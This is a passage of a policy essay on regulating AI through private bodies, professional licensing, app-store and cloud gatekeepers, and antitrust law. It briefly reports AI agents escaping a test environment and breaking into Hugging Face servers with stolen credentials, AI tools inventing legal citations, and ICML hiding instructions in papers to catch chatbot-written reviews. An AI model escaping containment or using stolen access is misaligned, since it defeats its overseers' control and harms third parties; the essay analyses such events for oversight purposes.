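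The episode is strong evidence against leaving AI review voluntary for long. It does not prove that compulsory review would be enough, since several ordinary banks also failed or needed rescue despite compulsory supervision. Because the supervisor was public, the episode is also better evidence about weak powers than about private control. Hassabis's plan would strengthen the regulator's powers later. Unless the law fixed a date for this, developers who disliked the first reviews would have a strong reason to argue that the process had not yet proved itself.

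### How much power a private body may hold

If a law made review compulsory, the Constitution would limit the industry regulator's power. Courts have held that Congress may let a private body help a public agency only if the agency keeps final authority. FINRA has survived most constitutional challenges because the SEC approves its rules and can reverse its penalties.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a Utah brokerage, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA had accused Alpine of breaking an earlier order more than 35,000 times and was trying to expel it through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it and would probably have destroyed the firm in the meantime. The court held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that this gave a private body too much power, but it let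 FINRA continue with the hearing.

An AI regulator could comply with this ruling by holding back a release for only a few days on its own authority and leaving any longer delay to a public agency. The agency would need to decide quickly, because a mistaken block could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights released by mistake cannot be recalled. Congress has fixed the law behind a private regulator before. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against the law behind a new private authority for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and another court upheld the amended law.

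Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas takes the general case for delegation seriously because the government has less expertise than the developers and writes rules too slowly, and because other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than a US agency. But he considers the case incomplete because self-regulation under public audit has failed in recurring ways and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

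SAFA avoids the constitutional problem by holding no public power, but this also means it can't impose a serious penalty. To do so, it would need an agency above it, and that agency would answer to the president. Gadinis points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss the heads of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. The SEC could correct an AI regulator that favoured its members, as it corrected the NASD in 1996, but a president could therefore also use the SEC to punish a developer for political reasons. Published reasons and a prompt appeal to a court would limit the risk of political punishment while leaving the final decision with public officials.

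## Professional associations

FINRA can bar an individual broker as well as a firm, but law, medicine and the other older professions mainly regulate individuals. Regulating individuals could be useful in AI because the people who train and test a frontier model may learn of a danger long before any outsider does. A professional duty could require them to report it even when their employer would prefer that they stay silent.

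### From the exam to the loss of a licence

In most American states, a new lawyer must pass an exam and a character check before the state's highest court grants a licence, and must then follow the state's code of conduct. Clients, judges and other lawyers can complain about a breach. A disciplinary board hears the evidence, and the court can suspend or revoke the licence. Practising without a licence is illegal, so a lawyer who loses one can't simply turn to a more lenient licensing body. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body with no licensing power, writes model rules that states adopt in their own versions.

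An Ohio case went through most of these steps, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer filed a brief citing four cases that AI had invented. The other side noticed within about two weeks. The judge ordered her to produce the cases, and she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names before admitting that she had used AI and could not find the originals. The judge fined her $7,500.

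The local bar association had meanwhile filed a complaint covering five client matters. A board heard it in March 2026, and on 24 November the state's supreme court suspended her indefinitely for several violations, including the invented cases.

Clients can also sue for malpractice, and a breach of the professional code can serve as evidence of negligence, much as a breach of a technical standard can. A couple in an unrelated roofing dispute won $625,000 from the same lawyer in a malpractice suit. By the March hearing she had paid none of the court-ordered penalties, but the suspension works whether or not she pays.

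### Invented citations

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its existing rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits or consult someone who does, protect clients' secrets, check the output before giving it to a court, and supervise staff who use AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time spent, however long the work would have taken without AI. The opinion is advisory, and courts punish lawyers under older rules, such as the federal rule that whoever signs a brief certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

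The penalties have grown. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case. In March 2026 a federal appeals court ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, double costs and their opponents' legal fees, which came to more than $30,000 according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Three months later another appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. One of them had told the judges three times that AI "was not used". The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill AI, which sells legal software, lists 19 American matters, and in 13 of them the court imposed non-monetary sanctions. In several, the court stressed both the mistake and the lawyer's later dishonesty.

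Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). On balance, Charlotin does not consider this number large.

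The database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. Recent quarters are probably incomplete, so the apparent peak early in the year may not be real. The database now has 944 cases from earlier years, but it held only about 712 cases on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older cases after that date, which raised the count by a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by as much, it will reach 500, and the fall from the first quarter may disappear.

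Two narrower counts were still rising in the autumn. According to Vaquill AI's reading of the database, American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The monthly average rose from 17 in 2025 to 39 in 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee counts confirmed and suspected cases. His total was 76 on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

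There is little sign that sanctions have slowed the problem. Pfefferkorn observed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem had persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. An Alabama judge wrote in 2025 that reprimands and modest fines were not deterring lawyers. Charlotin credits the recent fall largely to better AI tools. A fairer test would compare courts that punish heavily with courts that don't, but nobody appears to have published one.

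Small fines may not change a lawyer's habits. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee needs four hours, worth $1,200, to check a brief. Suppose also that one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and that courts punish half of those. A $5,000 fine then costs the lawyer an average of $250 per unchecked brief, which is less than the cost of checking. A suspension that costs $150,000 in lost income averages $7,500 per unchecked brief, which makes checking much cheaper. Neither penalty will deter lawyers who believe that their AI tool never invents cases.

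Better tools also change which mistakes reach the court. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a later court had overturned. Because those decisions are real, a quick search to confirm that they exist won't expose the error.

Courts catch invented citations because briefs are open to inspection, the other side has a strong reason to look for errors, and looking up a case takes a minute. Safety work at a frontier developer mostly stays inside the company, where no opposing party checks for careless tests.

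### Medical boards and chatbots

California has extended the authority of health licensing boards to AI companies. Under AB 489, in force since January 2026, developers and operators may not use titles or phrases that imply that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed health professional. The board for the relevant profession can act against companies that violate the law.

A board can enforce this law without understanding the model, because the forbidden words appear on the screen. But the law does not improve the advice. A company could rename its "AI doctor" a "health helper" and leave every answer unchanged.

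### What computing lacks

| Step | American lawyers | American software and AI engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry exam | Required in most states | None required |
| Licence | Needed to practise | Not needed for almost any job |
| Code | Binding on everyone with a licence | Binding on members of an association |
| Hearing | Disciplinary board, then the state's highest court | The association's own committee, mostly in private |
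| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the right to practise | Expulsion from the association |
| Malpractice suits | Courts apply the profession's standard | Courts have generally refused to treat programmers as a profession |

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are the main professional bodies. Under the ACM's code, members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning and may have to blow the whistle if their managers ignore a danger. IEEE members promise to put public safety first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public, which is more than most lawyers' codes require.

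The penalties are light by comparison. Under its 2022 procedure, the ACM could send a letter of admonishment, ban a member from its conferences or journals for a time, or expel the member. The IEEE can censure, suspend or expel. An engineer at a frontier developer could lose either membership and continue working, and one who never joined has no membership to lose. In the two-part model, *V* is close to zero for anyone who does not publish research.

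The ACM also receives few complaints under its ethics code. In 2023 it reported five to ten a year, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about publications were far more common, at about 100 a year, of which 35 were actionable. Volunteers investigate the complaints. According to Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, the ethics committee had 21 members in 2023–24, four of them known to be from industry, and no budget for complaints. It was also exploring how to apply the code to non-members.

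Most findings stay confidential, which protects people from lasting disgrace over a small offence but means an employer may never hear of a serious one. When the ACM considered disclosing more, its law firm warned of a significant risk of defamation claims. A licensing board faces less risk because the law requires it to publish its decisions.

### The licence that few engineers wanted

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed licensing the following year, arguing that too little was yet known about software engineering for a licence to assure the public that software was safe. Other engineering bodies still developed a national exam, first offered in 2013.

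Only 81 candidates took the software engineering PE exam over five sittings, and NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, ended it after April 2019. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering exam had 317, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

One obstacle, as IEEE-USA pointed out, was that candidates first had to pass an exam in general engineering, for which many competent programmers had not studied. The larger problem was that programmers did not need the licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and the NCEES's director of exams said it was hard to attract candidates where state boards did not regulate the profession. An AI safety licence would probably fail for the same reason unless someone required a licensed engineer's signature before a release.

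### Research conferences

Conferences have more power over AI researchers than the associations do, because a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, can get its author a job. Reviewers at NeurIPS can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, and the organisers can reject it even if the science is good, though they rarely do. In 2020, the first year of the process, they rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

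In March 2026, the conference ICML rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had used AI to write their reviews after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers under review that made a chatbot insert particular phrases, and they found those phrases in hundreds of reviews. The penalty worked because the reviewers were also authors. It hurt their co-authors too, including those who had broken no rule.

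Courts fine lawyers for citing invented sources, but conferences and journals have been less strict. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted. The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers across several fields and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Far fewer people look for false references in papers than in court filings, because reviewers are unpaid volunteers with no client who gains from finding one.

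Conference reviewers also judge only the work that researchers submit. Frontier developers announce their most capable models on their own websites, and they can still release a model after a conference rejects the paper about it.

### Does licensing raise quality?

Evidence from other occupations gives only modest support for licensing. In 2015 the White House reviewed 12 studies of stricter licensing, two of which found better quality. Dentistry is a good test because teeth are easy to inspect. The economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the dental health of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with tougher licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more.

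A larger study of an online market for home repairs, by Chiara Farronato and colleagues, likewise linked stricter rules to higher prices and less competition but not to happier customers. But customers may not notice bad wiring until it causes a fire, so their ratings are a weak measure of safety.

There is better evidence for licensing in midwifery. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times in the early twentieth century, so D. Mark Anderson and colleagues could compare places before and after licensing began. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Doctors already knew that clean hands and instruments prevented fatal infections, and licensing could spread this practice to the many midwives who had no training.

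AI safety has some practices of this kind, such as protecting model weights with ordinary computer security. But on harder problems, such as telling whether a model is hiding its abilities, an examiner would not know which answers to mark correct. A licence could then entrench one school of thought and keep out people with better ideas, much as the ACM feared for software in 1999.

The US Supreme Court has twice ruled against professions that protected their own income in the name of safety. The first was the National Society of Professional Engineers, which later helped to develop the software exam. Its code forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to design cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence in 1978, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition, so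 a private association could not justify a ban on price bidding by arguing that competition was harmful.

The second case concerned a state agency, North Carolina's dental board. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Shops and salons had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and others to stop. In 2015 the Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

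The dentists' conduct was close to the capture of a regulator by the firms it oversees. A board of engineers from the leading AI developers could do something similar by deciding that only people trained at such companies were fit to test models. The 1978 ruling would also make it risky for an association to tell its members to refuse work for developers that release models quickly, even if the association sincerely believed that speed was dangerous. Neither ruling prevents a profession from setting honest rules on competence, and active state supervision would answer the objection in the dentists' case.

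### Engineers who refuse or report

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their numbers gave them some protection, since a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of scarce specialists. They also revealed no secrets and did not threaten to stop work. By contrast, an engineer who reports a particular fault usually has few allies and may have to disclose something confidential.

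A dispute at OpenAI that October shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. In July, some of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring,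 and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that the way OpenAI spoke about their departure had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more readily against people it finds inconvenient. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation matters.

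A licence would help such researchers only if courts recognised the duties that came with it. Two American cases suggest when they might. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), a New York law firm dismissed a lawyer who insisted on reporting a colleague's misconduct. The state's highest court let the lawyer sue, because the profession's rules required the report and he could have lost his licence by staying silent. In *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980), a doctor at a drug company refused to work on a medicine for infants that contained a large amount of saccharin. New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee, but the doctor lost because her code did not clearly forbid the research and the court saw the dispute as an honest disagreement between doctors.

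Many disputes about AI safety would look more like the doctor's case. An engineer who refuses to falsify a test result could point to a plain rule, but one who thinks a model needs another month of testing would face colleagues with the same licence who disagree. The OpenAI researchers would also have had to show that their duty covered what they shared and with whom, since professional codes usually protect an employer's secrets too. An employer could also retaliate by filing a complaint against an engineer's licence.

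Requiring a licensed signature would not give any one engineer a veto, because the developer could ask another. Suppose a developer employs 20 licensed engineers, each with a 90% chance of refusing to approve a dangerous model. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 12%, so the company will probably find someone to sign. Refusals would have more effect if the company had to report each one to an outside body before asking the next engineer.

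## How law directs and limits private enforcers

Unlike a licensing board, which gets its power from a statute, an app store or cloud company already has power because developers need what it supplies. Governments use that power by ordering or pressing gatekeepers to enforce a rule, and restrain it mainly through competition law. These aims conflict because a law that helps developers bypass a gatekeeper does so whether or not the gatekeeper is fair.

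### Age checks in Texas and Utah

The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) makes app stores check their customers' ages. When someone in Texas opens an account, the store must place them in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. It must link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for each download or purchase. It must also show the parent the age rating the developer gave the app and the developer's reasons for it.

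In the two-part model, a statute raises *L*, the gatekeeper's loss if someone finds that it did nothing. Published figures for the Texas penalty differ. Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) gives $10,000 for developers. *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce*, from CCIA, a trade association that sued to stop the law, gives $50,000 per violation. Even at $10,000 each, 1,000 violations could cost a store $10 million.

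However, the law requires the store to check the customer, not the app. The owners of Larkfoto, the imaginary photo app that undresses people, could rate it suitable for nine-year-olds, and a parent who saw only a photo editor would probably agree to the download. The law bars developers from knowingly misstating a rating, but the store does not have to test whether the rating is accurate. The store is also not liable for faulty age checks if it follows "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. Companies that write those standards therefore help decide what the statute requires of them.

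A federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked Texas's App Store Accountability Act on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*). On 4 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce the law while the case continues. The court reasoned in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026) that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Courts are more lenient towards limits on commercial speech, so Texas needs only a "reasonable fit" between its law and the aim of protecting children.

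The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). No court has yet given a final ruling. The think tank ITIF objects in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) that Texas has "deputized" the stores to control access to protected speech. If the Fifth Circuit's reasoning stands, states might also find it easier to require stores to demand evidence of safety testing from AI apps, since that too would be a condition on a sale.

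Utah passed its law before Texas but will apply it later. Under the Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026), the duties start on 6 May 2027. Only a harmed minor or the minor's parent can sue, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can sue a store that enforces its terms against a minor without parental consent, knowingly misstates what it tells parents, or improperly shares age data. They cannot sue solely because a store failed to check ages, so a store that skipped the checks would risk little unless a family had another ground to sue.

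Utah's attorney general could enforce the state's app store law until amendments removed that power. Loeb & Loeb's *Update on Utah App Store Law* (2026) explains that CCIA dropped its lawsuit against the attorney general in April 2026 for this reason. The change weakens the law, but it also makes the law harder to challenge in court, because opponents now have no obvious official to sue.

### The Take It Down Act

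The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty includes AI-generated images and has applied since 19 May 2026. The Act covers sites and apps that serve the public and host users' content, and those that regularly deal in nonconsensual intimate images, according to Proskauer's *Take It Down Act Signed into Law* (2025).

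If a platform misses the deadline, victims can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as the agency explains in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. If handling a request costs a platform $20, ignoring it saves money only when the chance of a full penalty is below about 1 in 2,650.

The same arithmetic encourages platforms to remove too much. A platform could save most of the $20 by deleting whatever anyone reports. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal.

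The Act does much less about the tools that make the images. In May 2026 the FTC warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. A company could fix that by adding a request form and still sell the tool. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images or threaten to, but a picture that Larkfoto sends only to the user who asked for it may not count as published. A British government proposal from April 2026, reported in IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, would apply directly to Larkfoto's owners because it would criminalise supplying nudification tools.

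The FTC also sent reminders to Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and 13 other large companies. But app stores list Larkfoto without publishing its pictures, so the removal duty gives them little new reason to drop the app. San Francisco's demand that the stores remove specific apps was a more direct threat.

### Reasons and appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to correct both failures to act on illegal content and unjustified restrictions on users. A hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it does nothing after receiving a notice that makes illegal content obvious. When it restricts content or closes an account for breaking the law or its terms, it must normally tell the user why.

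Online platforms above a certain size, including the main app stores, must also accept complaints about a decision, free of charge, for at least six months after making it, and may not leave those complaints entirely to software. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too. If a woman reports Larkfoto and the store keeps it, she can challenge that decision, which Apple's own guidelines do not let her do. If her complaint fails, she can go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind the store.

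Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or more than $24 billion for a company with Apple's sales. The first fine, against X in December 2025, was €120 million, so the maximum is a poor estimate of a store's likely loss. The procedures also raise *c*, the cost of review. The higher cost should make a store more careful about removals, but without the threat of fines it might also make the store less willing to look for offenders.

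A cloud company that cuts off an AI developer over unlawful content or a breach of its content rules may also have to give the developer reasons. But the duty to hear complaints applies to platforms that spread content to the public, and usually not to companies that only rent out computing. The law therefore gives a small app developer more procedural rights than a frontier developer would have against its cloud host.

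### The removal of immigration apps

Officials can also get a gatekeeper to act without a statute. ICEBlock was a free iPhone app that let people report where they had seen immigration officers. On 2 October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so. Apple told the app's developer, Joshua Aaron, about the removal the same day, according to his *Amended Complaint* (2026). His original complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App*, says this was apparently the first time Apple had removed a US-based app at the US government's demand.

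Apple removed similar apps that month, including Red Dot and Eyes Up. AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment* reports that Apple cited both guideline 1.1.1, which bans defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content, and information from law enforcement. Eyes Up used publicly available information to track immigration enforcement, so the guideline was a poor fit.

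Three months later, Apple kept X and Grok in its store while it privately negotiated fixes to stop their sexual deepfakes. Senator Ron Wyden's office attributed the faster removal of the immigration apps to pressure from political leaders at the Department of Homeland Security. The cases also differed because a filter could fix Grok, whereas officials objected to ICEBlock's whole purpose. Officials also said the immigration apps endangered officers' lives, and a store could reasonably act quickly on a credible warning of violence.

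Under the model, Apple's incentives may also explain the difference in speed. Removing a free app cost Apple almost no income, while keeping it risked a conflict with a department that was already suing Apple under antitrust law. Nobody has shown that officials mentioned the lawsuit, but Apple already knew about it. Removing Grok would have meant a public fight with Elon Musk, and the senators who asked for its removal had no power to penalise Apple.

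Apple's removal of the immigration apps shows two signs of capture by a government. An official's displeasure prompted the removals, and Apple relied on a rule written for another purpose. But the removals all came from one campaign, and the case for calling Apple captured would be stronger if it also removed apps on other subjects whenever officials objected.

### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment protects speech only from the government, so it doesn't stop Apple from refusing an app. A developer who challenges a refusal on First Amendment grounds therefore has to show that officials coerced the store. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court explained how to show such coercion.

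Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. Some of that insurance broke state law. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. Her department then advised banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA, and several insurers cut ties with it.

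The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. Officials may criticise a group, try to persuade companies to avoid it, and punish real violations. They may not threaten a company in order to suppress someone else's speech. The test, as quoted in AEI's *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, is whether their conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" for that purpose. Courts usually consider four things:

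- the official's words and tone
- the official's power over the company
- whether the company took the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned harmful consequences

No single factor is decisive. Aaron's case depends on whether Bondi's department threatened Apple or only persuaded it. In April 2026 another federal judge, Alonso, sided with the makers of Eyes Up and a Facebook group that tracked immigration officers in Chicago, and called officials' social media posts "thinly veiled threats," according to Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*. The ruling was preliminary and against the officials, and it did not require Apple, a private company, to restore an app.

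Officials who pressure companies privately are much harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, would probably cause future removals of their posts. Bondi's public boast was evidence of a link to the government that developers would normally struggle to prove.

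For AI, the official's purpose matters as much as the threat. Suppose an official threatens to cancel a cloud company's contracts unless it drops an AI developer. If the official is acting because the developer's chatbot mocked the president, *Vullo* gives the developer a strong case. If the official is acting because thieves are copying a dangerous model from the developer's servers, the purpose is not to suppress speech, and *Vullo* would probably not help. The developer would still need to know the real reason, which is one argument for written orders, such as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, over informal calls, provided officials include the reason in the order.

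### A letter about boiler parts

Competitors can misuse a private rule too. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes boiler safety codes, which most American states had made law by the 1970s. One section covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small company, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a short time delay and won over an important customer in 1971.

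John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the section. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay was acceptable. James helped draft it, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who wrote the answer without consulting the full subcommittee. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, suggested that a delay would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

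Hydrolevel sued, and all the defendants except ASME settled. A jury found against ASME and awarded $3.3 million before the tripling that antitrust law requires, but an appeals court ordered the damages recalculated. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability 6–3. ASME had argued that it gained nothing from the scheme and had not approved it. The Court answered that customers believed the letter because it carried ASME's authority, and that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse.

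### A packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 a proposal to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires had passed the association's expert panels and needed approval at its annual meeting. Indian Head was one of the companies that made the tubing. Allied Tube and other steel companies, which sold the established alternative, spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Organisers directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

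The association decided that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before the damages were tripled. Allied Tube argued that antitrust law protected its conduct as an attempt to influence legislation, because governments routinely adopted the code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. The association was a private body whose members had their own economic interests, so packing its meeting differed from lobbying a legislature. The Court did not object to steel companies arguing against plastic on the merits.

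### When AI developers agree on safety rules

The same thing could happen in a standards body for frontier AI. If an employee of a large developer drafted the body's opinion that a small rival's monitoring method was inadequate, the body might have to pay for the rival's losses. If each $1,000 membership carried a vote, a group of developers could buy 200 votes for $200,000, far less than the value of a lost sale to a government department.

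The simplest protection is to keep competitors out of rulings on individual products, publish the reasons for those rulings and limit each company's votes. The threat of damages might otherwise make the body too timid to say that a method is unsafe. Congress reduced that risk in 2004 by exempting standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government of their work, but it did not protect the companies taking part.

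American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The risk grows with how much of each developer's freedom an agreement removes:

| Agreement among developers | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results from the same safety tests | Low | Customers can compare models, and each developer still decides what to release |
| Refuse to release a model that fails a shared test | Moderate | It keeps products off the market, but a sound test open to everyone may improve quality |
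| Delay all new models by six months | High | Competitors are jointly restricting supply |

A sincere belief that speed is dangerous may not justify the six-month delay under antitrust law. In the 1978 case on engineers' fees, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself threatened safety. Developers could argue that a short, published delay for a specific test benefits competition by making customers trust AI more. That argument gets weaker as the delay gets longer and its end less certain, and it would not satisfy critics who already describe the leading developers as a cartel.

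Antitrust law allows each developer to slow its own AI work. It also allows developers to lobby together for a law that slows everyone, because it protects genuine appeals to government even when the companies would profit. Before making a private agreement, developers can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue, but a favourable answer does not stop a competitor from suing for damages. The law thus encourages developers to seek a collective slowdown through public officials, who can require it of developers that would not join voluntarily.

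### Other routes to the user

Competition law also directly weakens platforms' power to exclude apps. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones and to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about such offers.

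Apple may still take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the phone and its operating system, such as checking apps from rival stores for malware and fraud. This exception fits an AI agent that steals passwords much better than an app that makes fake nudes or a chatbot that explains how to build a weapon, since neither of those harms the phone. In February 2025 the rival store AltStore PAL offered Europeans a pornography app, which Apple bans from its own store. Apple objected publicly but said EU law required it to allow the app.

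In the United States, the game maker Epic won the order that made Google carry rival app stores, though Google can still require those stores to block malware. In a separate Epic case, a 2021 order required Apple to let developers link to outside payment pages. In 2025 a judge found that Apple had disobeyed that order by charging a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through those links. An appeals court largely upheld the finding but said Apple might still be allowed to charge some fee.

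Taking payment outside Apple's system would make removal less harmful to Larkfoto, because it would still be able to contact its existing subscribers. It would also shift some of Apple's power over the app to banks and card networks, under whose rules merchants have even less opportunity to contest decisions.

The earlier Larkfoto example shows what is at stake. Suppose a store has two rules. One requires the filter against nude images, at $90,000 a year. The other forbids Larkfoto to mention lower prices on its website, which would cost it $120,000 a year. As before, the store catches half of all breaches:

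| | No rival store | One lenient rival | One rival, with a law making both stores require the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss for having no filter | $150,000 | $80,000 | $150,000 |
| Does Larkfoto add the filter? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected loss for mentioning prices | $150,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Does Larkfoto accept the price rule? | Yes | No | No |

Larkfoto can use a rival store to escape both the first store's abusive rule and its useful one. A law requiring every store to enforce the useful rule restores the penalty for breaking it without restoring the first store's power over prices. This works only if the rival store enforces the rule, and small stores are harder to supervise than two large ones. The legislature must also decide which rules to make mandatory. The Texas and Utah laws partly address the danger of self-serving enforcement by prohibiting stores from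 applying the required measures in an anticompetitive way.

Competition law has so far done less to weaken cloud companies' power over frontier developers. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and generally bans switching charges from January 2027. The ban will help a business with a large archive, but moving the half-trained frontier model in the earlier example would cost only about $700 at 5 cents a gigabyte. A developer that loses its host will have much more trouble finding another 50,000 chips than paying to move its model.
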